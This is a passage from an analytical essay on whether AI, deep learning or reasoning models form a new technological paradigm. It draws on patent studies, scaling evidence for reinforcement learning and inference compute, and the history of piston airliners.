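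The keyword search may also have favoured the team's conclusion. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of identifying AI patents in American data from 1990 to 2019. Of the patents that at least one method selected, only 1.37% were selected by all four. The keyword method showed the fastest growth in AI patenting, the widest range of uses and the least concentration among firms. Two of the other methods showed AI patenting slowing in recent years.

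A more basic problem is that none of the tests measures what engineers know. Damioli and colleagues say that a new paradigm requires people to "unlearn" established solutions, but they measure departure from the ICT paradigm by the patent applicants' industry. A retailer's patent on a recommendation system shows that AI has reached retailing, but earlier kinds of software reached retailing too. The team quotes Dosi's definition of a paradigm but expects a new one only every 50 or 60 years, which is closer to the spacing of Perez's revolutions.

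The data also stop a year before the Transformer and four years before GPT-3. The same tests would give conflicting results for the companies that make the leading models today. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, which suggests an established trajectory. But OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and leaders this young suggest a new paradigm.

### AI within the digital revolution

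*What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) places AI within the ICT revolution that began with the microprocessor, though it accepts that AI is almost certainly revolutionary in the sense that it will transform or eliminate many industries and create new ones. Placing AI within the ICT revolution is a claim about techno-economic paradigms, which cover whole economies, so it doesn't conflict with the claim that AI engineers have changed paradigm in Dosi's sense.

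Some evidence from firms suggests continuity. Damioli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Igna and Venturini, which found that innovative European companies with earlier ICT patents were more likely to patent in AI. But it also found that the drivers of innovation in AI and ICT were diverging.

Fanti and colleagues ask whether AI is a new general-purpose technology or the "long tail" of the ICT paradigm, and leave the question open. They describe AI as the meeting point of three trajectories: statistical and algorithmic methods, the growing supply of data, and improvements in processing and storage. Separating the three is helpful because one could end without the others. Chips could stop getting cheaper while algorithms kept improving, or a new method could displace neural networks and run on the same chips.

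Massimo Moggi, who co-wrote that paper, has since given a more definite answer. Moggi describes scaling as the dominant search heuristic in AI, but treats AI as a technological regime within a paradigm based on semiconductors. In this literature, a regime is the pattern of innovation in an industry, including how far advances build on earlier ones, how well innovators can protect their profits, and how firms compete. Moggi counts AI as the third digital regime, after the Internet in the 1990s and online platforms in the 2000s and 2010s.

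Moggi's main reason is that AI depends on chips, so a bottleneck in making them can hold back AI directly. This dependence also helps to explain who leads the field, because scaling favours companies with capital and computing power. Moggi expects this concentration to last unless scaling becomes less effective or governments widen access to computing and data. Companies that build applications on top of the models face lower barriers and more competition. This may partly reconcile Moggi's account with the patent study, since an applicant could patent a use of AI without being able to train a leading model.

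But the same paper describes rule-based symbolic AI and statistical AI as successive paradigms. Moggi adds that large language models extend the trajectory of deep learning without introducing a fundamentally new learning paradigm.

AI is therefore a regime within one paradigm, and a change between two other paradigms is taking place within AI. Both statements can be true only if "paradigm" is used at two different scales. Moggi's diagram suggests that it is, because it labels the semiconductor layer a *techno-economic* paradigm, which is Perez's term. Dosi reviewed the paper, but that doesn't tell us which sense he would apply to AI.

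A field can also depend on a technology without sharing its paradigm. Aircraft designers relied on aluminium but worked on different problems from metallurgists. Similarly, people who train neural networks need good chips, but they work from different exemplars than chip engineers and look for different improvements.

### A method of inventing

Cockburn and colleagues classify AI by its effects on other fields. They ask whether it is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves rapidly, has uses across many sectors and leads to further inventions in them. They also ask whether it is what the economist Zvi Griliches called "the invention of a method of inventing". In the 1950s, Griliches studied hybrid corn, whose breeders had found a general technique for producing new varieties suited to many localities.

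| | Not a general-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles |
| **A method of invention** | Fixed algorithms for analysing brain scans | Deep learning |

To see whether deep learning belonged in the last cell, they sorted 95,840 AI publications into robotics, symbolic systems and learning systems. By the end of 2015, nearly two thirds of new AI publications were outside computer science. Applications of learning systems to those fields made up just under half of the total. The patents were less varied, with 71% classified under computer hardware and software. They also thought it was too early to look for evidence that inventions in one field were helping the others.

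In *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) found that the use of deep learning as a research tool was growing exponentially across all the sciences. In the health sciences, however, papers that used it were less likely to combine knowledge from different areas in new ways, although they received more citations on average. Bianchini and colleagues inferred that deep learning was deepening existing knowledge, not overturning it. Both studies predate researchers' current uses of large language models.

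A method of invention can transform the fields that use it without changing the paradigm of the people who make it. Lenses, one of Cockburn's examples, were first used in spectacles and later opened up new areas of science through microscopes and telescopes. Astronomers had to rethink far more than lens grinders did. Cockburn's argument is therefore good evidence that deep learning matters in many fields, but it doesn't establish where AI's paradigm begins or ends.

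Cockburn and colleagues also call robotics, symbolic systems and deep learning three trajectories within AI, whereas Moggi calls symbolic AI a paradigm. Moggi's term fits Dosi's definition better, because writing rules and training networks require such different knowledge.

### Applying the definition at three levels

Each candidate can be described using the four parts of Dosi's concept.

| | Large language models | Deep learning | Computing as a whole |
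|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Preparing huge text collections and running long pretraining jobs | Designing many-layered networks and training them by correcting their errors | Semiconductor physics, chip manufacturing and general software |
| Exemplar | GPT-3 | AlexNet | The microprocessor |
| Search heuristic | Scale up pretraining | Prefer methods that gain from more computation | Make components smaller |
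| Criterion of progress | Competence across many tasks | Accuracy on new examples | Speed and cost of computation |

All three columns can be filled in, so we can't identify the right level just by checking for the four parts. The levels differ much more in what they imply about replacement.

| Possible change | Large language models | Deep learning | Computing as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another neural network design replaces the Transformer | Continues | Continues | Continues |
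| Neural networks learn mainly by acting, with little human text | Ends | Unclear | Continues |
| A method without deep networks takes over | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| The same networks run on devices other than transistors | Continues | Continues | Ends |

Replacing the Transformer would be big news in the industry, but it need not end anything in the table. Dosi and Nelson note that a design is generally one of many that the same knowledge base allows. Engineers could change the design and keep most of what they know about training, as they did when they moved from convolutional networks to Transformers.

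Learning mainly by acting, as Sutton proposes, is harder to classify. It may or may not be a new paradigm, depending on whether engineers would need very different training algorithms. It could use just as many chips as current methods and still be a different paradigm. Dosi and Nelson warn that two ways of making something can look similar in their inputs but rest on very different knowledge.

The last row shows that deep learning could outlast the transistor if another device did the same arithmetic. It is therefore misleading to picture AI's paradigm as contained within a larger one, which it could not outlast.

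Anyone who predicts the end of a paradigm should decide beforehand how broadly to define it. Otherwise, a defender of deep learning could say after its replacement that the paradigm survives because computing continues, and a critic could declare the paradigm over whenever a new kind of model appears. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) takes a similar precaution by looking for shifts within a broadly defined field and ranking each discovery against others in it.

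The evidence best supports treating deep learning as the paradigm when asking which methods will replace today's. Much of what engineers knew carried over from AlexNet to GPT-3, while skill in writing rules helped little in training networks. The case for treating large language models as their own paradigm is weaker, because most of the knowledge behind them is specialized deep learning. They are still worth following separately, since a company that has invested heavily in text and pretraining could lose much of its advantage even if deep learning continued.

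Analysing computing as a whole is better for studying how AI will spread through the economy, who will profit from it and how a chip shortage would affect it, but it helps little in predicting AI's methods. AI already depended on the microprocessor in the 1980s, when large companies were adopting expert systems built from hand-written rules, and they could not have predicted from that dependence that systems trained on data would become dominant.

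## From bigger training runs to reasoning and inference

From 2020 to 2024, scaling a language model mostly meant giving it a bigger pretraining run. Since then, developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning and into the computation a model uses for each answer. People in the industry often call this a new paradigm. If it were one in Dosi's sense, the trajectory that GPT-3 started would already be over, even though the same companies are still training Transformers.

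### From o1 to the models of 2026

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and published two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied the compute for either reinforcement learning or inference. Just afterwards, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes, reports appeared that larger pretraining runs were no longer improving models enough to justify the cost.

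In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, R1, with its parameters and a paper on how it was trained. This made R1 much easier to copy than o1, whose details OpenAI had kept secret. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first training it on worked solutions. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

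A month later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times more pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Many users were disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. It was also expensive, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o, according to a set of notes titled *GPT 4.5*. GPT-4.5 did predict text better than its predecessors, as scaling laws imply, although the notes call it a nail in the coffin for those laws. Users were disappointed because the better prediction was worth so little to them at that price.

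GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to OpenAI's focus on post-training (the stages after pretraining) with a smaller model.

Transformer gives two reasons to regard this as a pause in pretraining. The first is a shortage of chips: continuing the old trend would have taken a run of about 10^27 operations, which You estimates would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The second is that reasoning offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, so for a while there was little reason to pay for a giant run.

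The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the idea of a pause. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again early in the year. Anthropic's newly published loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a sharp drop in loss for the November model and a clear gain in capability over Fable 5.2. But the revival may not have depended on enormous training runs. The same report quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train.

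### How a model learns to reason at length

A Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. It makes one pass through its layers to answer a hard question in one token, but if it first writes 1,000 tokens of working, it makes about 1,000 more passes, each of which can use the results of the earlier ones. Pretrained models can produce such working to some extent when a user asks them to think step by step, but they often fail to detect mistakes or stray from the problem.

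Reinforcement learning improves the working without anyone having to grade it line by line. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program checks each final answer and gives attempt i a reward, rᵢ, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, the algorithm then compares each reward with the average for that problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

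Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to A. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

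Models tend to be right more often when they check their steps or start again after an error, so training reinforces those habits, which also use more tokens. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, without instructions to write more. Answers can become too long, so Khatri and colleagues limited the reasoning to 12,288 tokens in most of their experiments. When a model reached the limit, their software inserted a sentence saying that time was up.

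This kind of training works best when a program can check the result, such as a numerical answer or code that has to pass tests. AlphaGo similarly depended on games with a clear winner. Reasoning models have extended the approach to a much wider range of problems, but it is harder to apply to an essay or a business plan.

### Spending more on each answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. Each step can build on the last, but the chain has to fit in the amount of text the model can read at once.

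A developer can also draw many separate attempts. If each has a chance p of being right and they are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 81% of the time. The developer still needs a way to identify it. A program can do this if it can test the answers. Otherwise, the developer might choose the most common answer, but this fails when the model usually makes the same mistake.

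Teams of agents combine the two approaches. One copy of the model divides up a job, other copies work on the parts, and they exchange results. No single copy has to hold all the reasoning, so a team can use far more tokens than one chain could. But the agents spend some of those tokens coordinating, and an early mistake can spread.

The returns diminish in each case. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, multiplying inference compute by 100 typically raises a reasoning model's score on a hard benchmark from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but single tasks cost around $3,000 at its most expensive setting, according to *Scaling inference*, a January 2025 post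 on LessWrong.

A rising line on such a chart does not prove that a model reasons well, because drawing more samples from a weaker model also gives a nearly straight line when the compute axis is logarithmic. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* concludes that OpenAI's chart could not show how much better o1 was than this brute-force method, though its guess is that o1 was better.

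### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Pretraining had reliable scaling laws by 2022. For reinforcement learning, the first large study was that of Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters solving mathematics problems. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that the model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

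R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If the starting score is 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 2, the model scores 40% at C_mid, 56% with three times that compute and 59.6% with ten times, after which more compute can add at most 0.4 percentage points.

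Pretraining curves also flatten, but their irreducible loss is mainly a property of the text, whereas the ceiling in reinforcement learning depends on the method. In one experiment, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, though they slowed progress at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Several other popular techniques changed only the speed of progress.

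To test the curve, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The prediction was close, but it covered only a doubling of compute, whereas DeepMind's forecast for Chinchilla went almost 200 times beyond its fixed-budget experiments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds predictions reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics, and less reliable for coding and planning. It compares the S-curve with a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the data very well, because most training runs end long before any plateau. A developer therefore can't tell from a short run where the ceiling is, or be very confident that there is one.

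### Dividing compute between the two stages

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to split it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Testing every split on a leading model would cost far too much, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then trained them to write out possible continuations, and finally applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

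Their formula for the share of puzzles solved is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute for reinforcement learning. The first term, f(L), is the score at a reference level of compute, C_ref. The second is how much the score changes with each tenfold change in C. Better pretraining helps in both terms. Models with a lower loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had seen more games also improved faster.

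Using this formula, the team calculated that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The best amount of pretraining data for a given pretraining budget remained close to the amount given by Chinchilla's rule. These percentages may not apply to commercial models, since the largest budget in the calculation was 10^21 operations. A single check with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same general pattern, but the team did not calculate the best split for it.

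The chess models also provide evidence in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, or produces new ones. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues mostly saw existing solutions become more likely. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes promoted a correct move that the model had given a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. For the larger models, it barely improved the chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right, and more pretraining often raised that chance by more than additional reinforcement learning did.

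### Ord's case that the gains came from inference

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He credited the reasoning model's improvement when both used the same number of tokens to reinforcement learning, and the rest of its improvement to longer reasoning.

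| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard contest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The distinction matters because longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. On MATH, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long.

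Ord's second argument is that reinforcement learning itself scales badly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times the reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord infers that matching a hundredfold increase in inference takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. This fits a chart for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%. By a rougher chain of estimates, Ord calculates that reinforcement learning would have to increase a millionfold to match one old GPT generation, which was a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

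One reason is that reinforcement learning provides so little information to learn from. Pretraining gives an error signal for every token, but in reinforcement learning the model may write 10,000 tokens and get a signal only for whether the final answer was right.

The early gains were cheap only because companies started from almost nothing. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump from scaling reinforcement learning before it became too expensive.

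### Replies to Ord

The first argument rests on one pair of models from one company, and even for that pair the split is open to question. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same pair and attributed about half the gain to each source. Ord's main correction is that the reasoning model writes about twice as much as the older one even with its reasoning mode switched off. That seems fair, but the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and Ord agrees that reinforcement learning made it possible to use them well. The percentages are therefore a better guide to where the costs fall than to how much progress would have happened without reinforcement learning.

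Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing a bigger job. Suppose one model spends $5 on an hour's work for which a person would charge $100, and a later model spends $50 on ten hours' work. The later model's inference bill is ten times as high but still 5% of the human cost. On this view, inference scaling is a worry only when the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge, because such a rise can't continue for long. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable in this sense, with exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

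It illustrates the argument with invented data, so this remains a conjecture. A reader suggested a simple test: check whether inference costs double faster than task length does. The objection also applies less well to Ord's three benchmarks, where the questions stayed the same and spending on each one rose.

Ord's forecast is hard to evaluate. The best models improved at least as fast in 2026 as in 2025, but pretraining had revived by then, so the gains don't show that reinforcement learning kept producing improvements. The calculation also assumes the method stays the same, but Khatri's team raised the ceiling by 9 points through better numerical precision, without any increase in scale.

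### Tillman on going beyond the training budget

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, makes a distinction that affects both sides of this argument. Suppose a developer trains a model with chains of at most 100,000 tokens. One kind of model improves as it uses more tokens, but only up to that length. Another kind keeps improving at a million tokens or more, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

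Tillman sets the baseline at the task size below which developers spent 99% of the training compute, so that one unusually long practice task can't determine the result. Two numbers then describe the ability. The ceiling is the largest multiple of the baseline that a model can use before it stops improving. The slope is the model's gain beyond the baseline divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. Suppose a model scores 50 at a baseline of 100,000 tokens and has been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase. The trend predicts a score of 70 at 10 million tokens. If the model scores 60, it has gained 10 points instead of 20, so its slope is one half.

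Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 had little or none of this ability, and that companies began to master it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. It should be easiest in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can test whether it is making progress. Outsiders can't check this directly, because companies don't publish how much compute they use for each training task.

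If Tillman is right, developers can avoid part of Ord's problem, because they wouldn't need to train on ever longer attempts to get the benefit of long attempts once the model is in use. But users would still have to pay for the tokens in those long attempts, so extrapolation makes Ord's point about running costs more important. It also makes progress harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes how capable the agent appears and how fast the frontier seems to be moving.

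### How much progress came from outside pretraining?

Models with the same pretraining loss but different abilities give the most direct estimate. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Jared Kaplan's post on measuring progress, lists several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
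| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run reduced the loss by 0.028, and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, o3's slightly lower loss would explain less than one of its 22 points. Anthropic's models gained less at nearly the same loss, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140.

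These comparisons include the step from ordinary models to reasoning models, which developers can take only once. Ivanov estimated progress after that step, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so improvement at fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

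The release date stands in for everything that changed over time apart from loss, so the 52% isn't all due to reinforcement learning. Some of it could come from distillation, if developers of open models trained them on the answers of stronger closed ones. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. For OpenAI, the share that came from outside pretraining was probably far above half in 2024 and 2025, when its models' loss hardly changed, and lower in 2026.

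### Is it a new paradigm?

| Part of the paradigm | Pretraining era | Since o1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Training deep networks on large text collections | The same, plus designing tasks, checking answers and keeping reinforcement learning stable | Mostly an addition |
| Exemplar | GPT-3 | o1 and R1 | New |
| Search heuristic | Scale up pretraining | Scale up pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference | Wider, but still favours computation |
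| Performance dimensions | Accuracy across many tasks | Hard reasoning, length of task and accuracy for a given inference budget | Partly new |
| Costs | Mainly paid before release | A larger share paid with each use | Substantial |

The best case for a new paradigm is that the model learns from a different source. Pretraining teaches it to continue text as people would have written it, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including solutions that nobody wrote down. Engineers who once looked for more text now look for tasks with checkable results, and they face problems that pretraining never had, such as runs in which every attempt fails. Bigger pretraining runs had also stopped bringing enough improvement for a time, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 even though it predicted text better. The number of tokens used per answer, which had mattered little, became one of the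 main things that developers try to increase, much as miniaturization became a main goal in electronics after the valve era.

The best case for continuity is that the new methods need the old ones. Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained network, because a network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct answer to reward. In the chess experiments, starting reinforcement learning too early brought limited gains, and pretraining loss predicted the final result. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI goes further and calls progress on compression the main way that surprising new capabilities emerge (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). GPT-4o and o3 are hard to reconcile with this view, since their abilities differ so much at the same loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a milder claim, quoted by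 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that the thing being scaled changes from time to time. Chip makers made a comparable change when they began adding processor cores instead of raising clock speeds.

The case for continuity is stronger if the knowledge base gets the most weight. Developers improve reasoning models by pretraining better base models, whereas engineers did not improve transistors by building better valves. DeepSeek also matched much of o1's performance within about four months, starting from a model it had already pretrained, so skill in the old methods was still useful. Reasoning models therefore look like a new direction within deep learning, with a new exemplar and a different pattern of costs. The case is less clear if large language models count as a paradigm of their own, because that paradigm's heuristic was to scale up pretraining.

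The judgement would change if a general model learned mainly from its own attempts and needed little human text to begin with. An increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning would be much weaker evidence for changing it. Grok 4's training apparently used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and the model still needed the pretraining first.

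## How technological trajectories end

The piston-engined airliner is one of the best-documented cases of a technological trajectory ending. It improved steadily for about twenty years before jets replaced it on long routes. Deep learning's trajectory continued despite a period in 2024 and 2025 when larger pretraining runs brought little improvement.

### Twenty years of piston airliners

The DC-3 of 1936 had two engines and carried 21 to 28 passengers. Douglas kept enlarging and improving the design until 1956, when Pan American introduced the DC-7C, a long-range version of the DC-7, which had entered service in 1953, according to the SFO Museum. The table compares Frenken and Leydesdorff's figures for the DC-3 with Plane & Pilot's for the DC-7.

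| | DC-3 | DC-7 | Increase | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 274 km/h | 557 km/h | 2.0 times | 3.6% |
| Range | 1,650 km | 7,460 km | 4.5 times | 7.8% |
| Take-off weight | 12.7 tonnes | 64.9 tonnes | 5.1 times | 8.5% |
| Engine power | 1,636 kW | 10,100 kW | 6.2 times | 9.5% |

Speed grew much more slowly than the rest, partly because it takes so much power. At high speed, the power needed to overcome air resistance is roughly

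P = ½ρAV³

where ρ is the density of the air, V is the speed, and A is the drag area, which measures how much the aircraft's shape resists the air. Doubling the speed takes eight times the power. Designers reduced this cost by flying higher, where the air is thinner, and by smoothing the aircraft's shape. NASA's *Quest for Performance* compares the P-51, an American fighter of the Second World War, with the SPAD XIII of the First. The P-51 weighed more than five times as much but had less than half the drag area.

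Propellers were a harder problem. A propeller's tip moves forward with the aircraft while also going round in a circle, so its speed through the air is

v = √(V² + (πnD)²)

where n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. Suppose a four-metre propeller turns 20 times a second. When the aircraft flies at 540 km/h, the tips move at 293 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound at 6,000 metres, which is about 316. At 720 km/h they move at 321 metres per second and break the sound barrier. Shock waves then form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. A smaller or slower propeller would delay the problem, but it would also push less air.

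According to NASA, the top speed of the best propeller aircraft in regular use rose from about 200 km/h in 1920 to over 700 km/h during the Second World War, then stopped rising. The record for specially built propeller aircraft rose from 204 km/h in 1913 to 755 km/h in 1939, but had only reached 777 km/h by 1969. The Soviet Tu-95 bomber does exceed 800 km/h with propellers, but it uses turbines, each several times as powerful as the largest piston engines on airliners.

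Engineers concluded from theory that the technology would fail under future conditions, although it still worked well. The historian Edward Constant coined the term "presumptive anomaly" for such cases. They are the closest counterpart in engineering to the anomalies that Kuhn thought led to scientific crises.

Piston engines kept improving anyway, but they became increasingly complex. Schaad, in *Piston Engines and the First Fifty Years of Powered Flight*, describes the Lockheed Starliner of 1956 as the technical peak of the piston airliner. Each of its four engines had 18 cylinders and produced 3,450 horsepower. Three turbines in each engine recovered about 550 horsepower from the exhaust. This turbo-compound design saved fuel but added weight and was less reliable. It was also a step toward an engine with no pistons. The World Airline Historical Society's *From Props To Jets* puts the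 practical speed limit for such airliners at about 560 to 600 km/h.

Jets didn't replace propeller airliners at once. The French Caravelle of 1955 could fly at over 775 km/h, but only for 1,740 km, hardly farther than a DC-3. Frenken and Leydesdorff consider it a commercial failure and attribute this partly to its short range. Boeing succeeded in 1957 with the 707, a long-range jet with swept-back wings that it had developed from its bombers. Airlines came to regard the Starliner as a stopgap until their jets arrived, and Lufthansa flew passengers in it for only nine years.

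### Trend, trajectory and paradigm

The end of a technology can mean any of three events, which happened at different times for the piston airliner.

| Event | Meaning | Date for piston aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| End of a performance trend | One measure stops improving | Mid-1940s, for the top speed of the fastest aircraft |
| End of a trajectory | Engineers stop improving the main trade-offs along that path | Late 1950s, for long-range airliners |
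| End of a paradigm | Engineers move to a different knowledge base and search heuristic | From 1957, over about 30 years |

The speed trend ended about a decade before the trajectory did. Airliners had always been slower than fighters, so they still had room to improve after fighters had reached the limit. Their range and weight kept rising until the end. Nobody could have told from a chart of range in 1956 that the technology was about to lose its main market. Whether a curve is rising or flat is therefore poor evidence of whether a paradigm is finished. OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, was flat in 2025, but the paradigm was not finished.

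A trajectory can also almost stop while the paradigm remains in use. NASA notes that the light aircraft of around 1980 had better radios, cabins and reliability than those of 1939, but almost the same aerodynamic layout. They still sold well. Piper had built over 25,000 of its Cherokee, a small piston-engined aircraft first produced in 1961, while total production of Douglas's DC-3 was a little over 10,000, including military versions.

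### Six ways for a trajectory to end

Devendra Sahal argued that an object can grow only so far before its shape and structure have to change. If a designer doubles every dimension of an aircraft, its weight rises about eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. Its minimum flying speed then rises by about 41%, so it needs a longer runway.

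Designers responded by adding flaps, which increase a wing's lift at low speed. NASA reports that the maximum lift coefficient, a measure of lift adjusted for speed and wing area, rose from about 1 in 1920 to about 3 on Lockheed's Constellation. The Constellation could fly as slowly as 160 km/h. With a coefficient of 1, its minimum speed would have been about 280 km/h.

Frenken and Leydesdorff go too far when they infer from Sahal's principle that development within any paradigm must eventually end, because engineers can often change a technology's form without leaving the paradigm. Douglas did so when it went from two engines on the DC-3 to four on the DC-4, and AI researchers did so when they added shortcut connections to networks that had become too deep to train well. But a change of form can affect who leads an industry. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992)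 finds that newcomers to the disk drive industry had the advantage in innovations that rearranged a drive's components, but not in innovations to the components themselves.

**Another component becomes the bottleneck.** The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg studied how an improvement in one part of a machine creates problems elsewhere. Dosi and Nelson recount his example of nineteenth-century machine tools. Users wanted tools that cut faster, but higher speeds put more stress on the blades, so inventors developed stronger materials. The faster blades then overheated, so inventors improved the cooling.

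Each of these bottlenecks kept the trajectory going, because it showed engineers what to work on next. A bottleneck ends a trajectory only if nobody can remove it with the field's existing knowledge. Propellers came close to being such a bottleneck in the 1940s, when more powerful engines could no longer make the fastest aircraft much faster.

**Each gain costs more than it is worth.** A trajectory can end long before it reaches a physical limit if buyers won't pay for the next improvement. The turbo-compound engine is a plausible case. Schaad attributes its limited success in aviation to its complexity, weight and poor reliability, and to its similarity to a turboprop, in which a turbine drives the propeller directly. But airlines already knew jets were coming when the turbo-compound Starliner was on sale, so its poor sales don't show how much they would have paid for better piston engines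 without that alternative.

**A rival technology changes which dimensions of performance matter.** Before the 1930s, airliners were fast but couldn't fly far enough to compete with trains and ships. Once American designers had increased their range, airliners beat trains on speed, comfort and price across the United States. Railway engineers could have spent years making trains cheaper to run without winning back passengers who wanted to cross the country in a day. Transistors similarly made the quality of the vacuum inside a tube irrelevant, because they don't need a vacuum.

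Arthur (2007) explains in *The structure of invention* that such rivals can arise when inventors start with a need that existing methods can't meet and have to look for a new principle. The turbojet is one of his examples of a radically new technology. Research on a rival can therefore begin while the old technology is still improving, if engineers expect the old technology to fall short.

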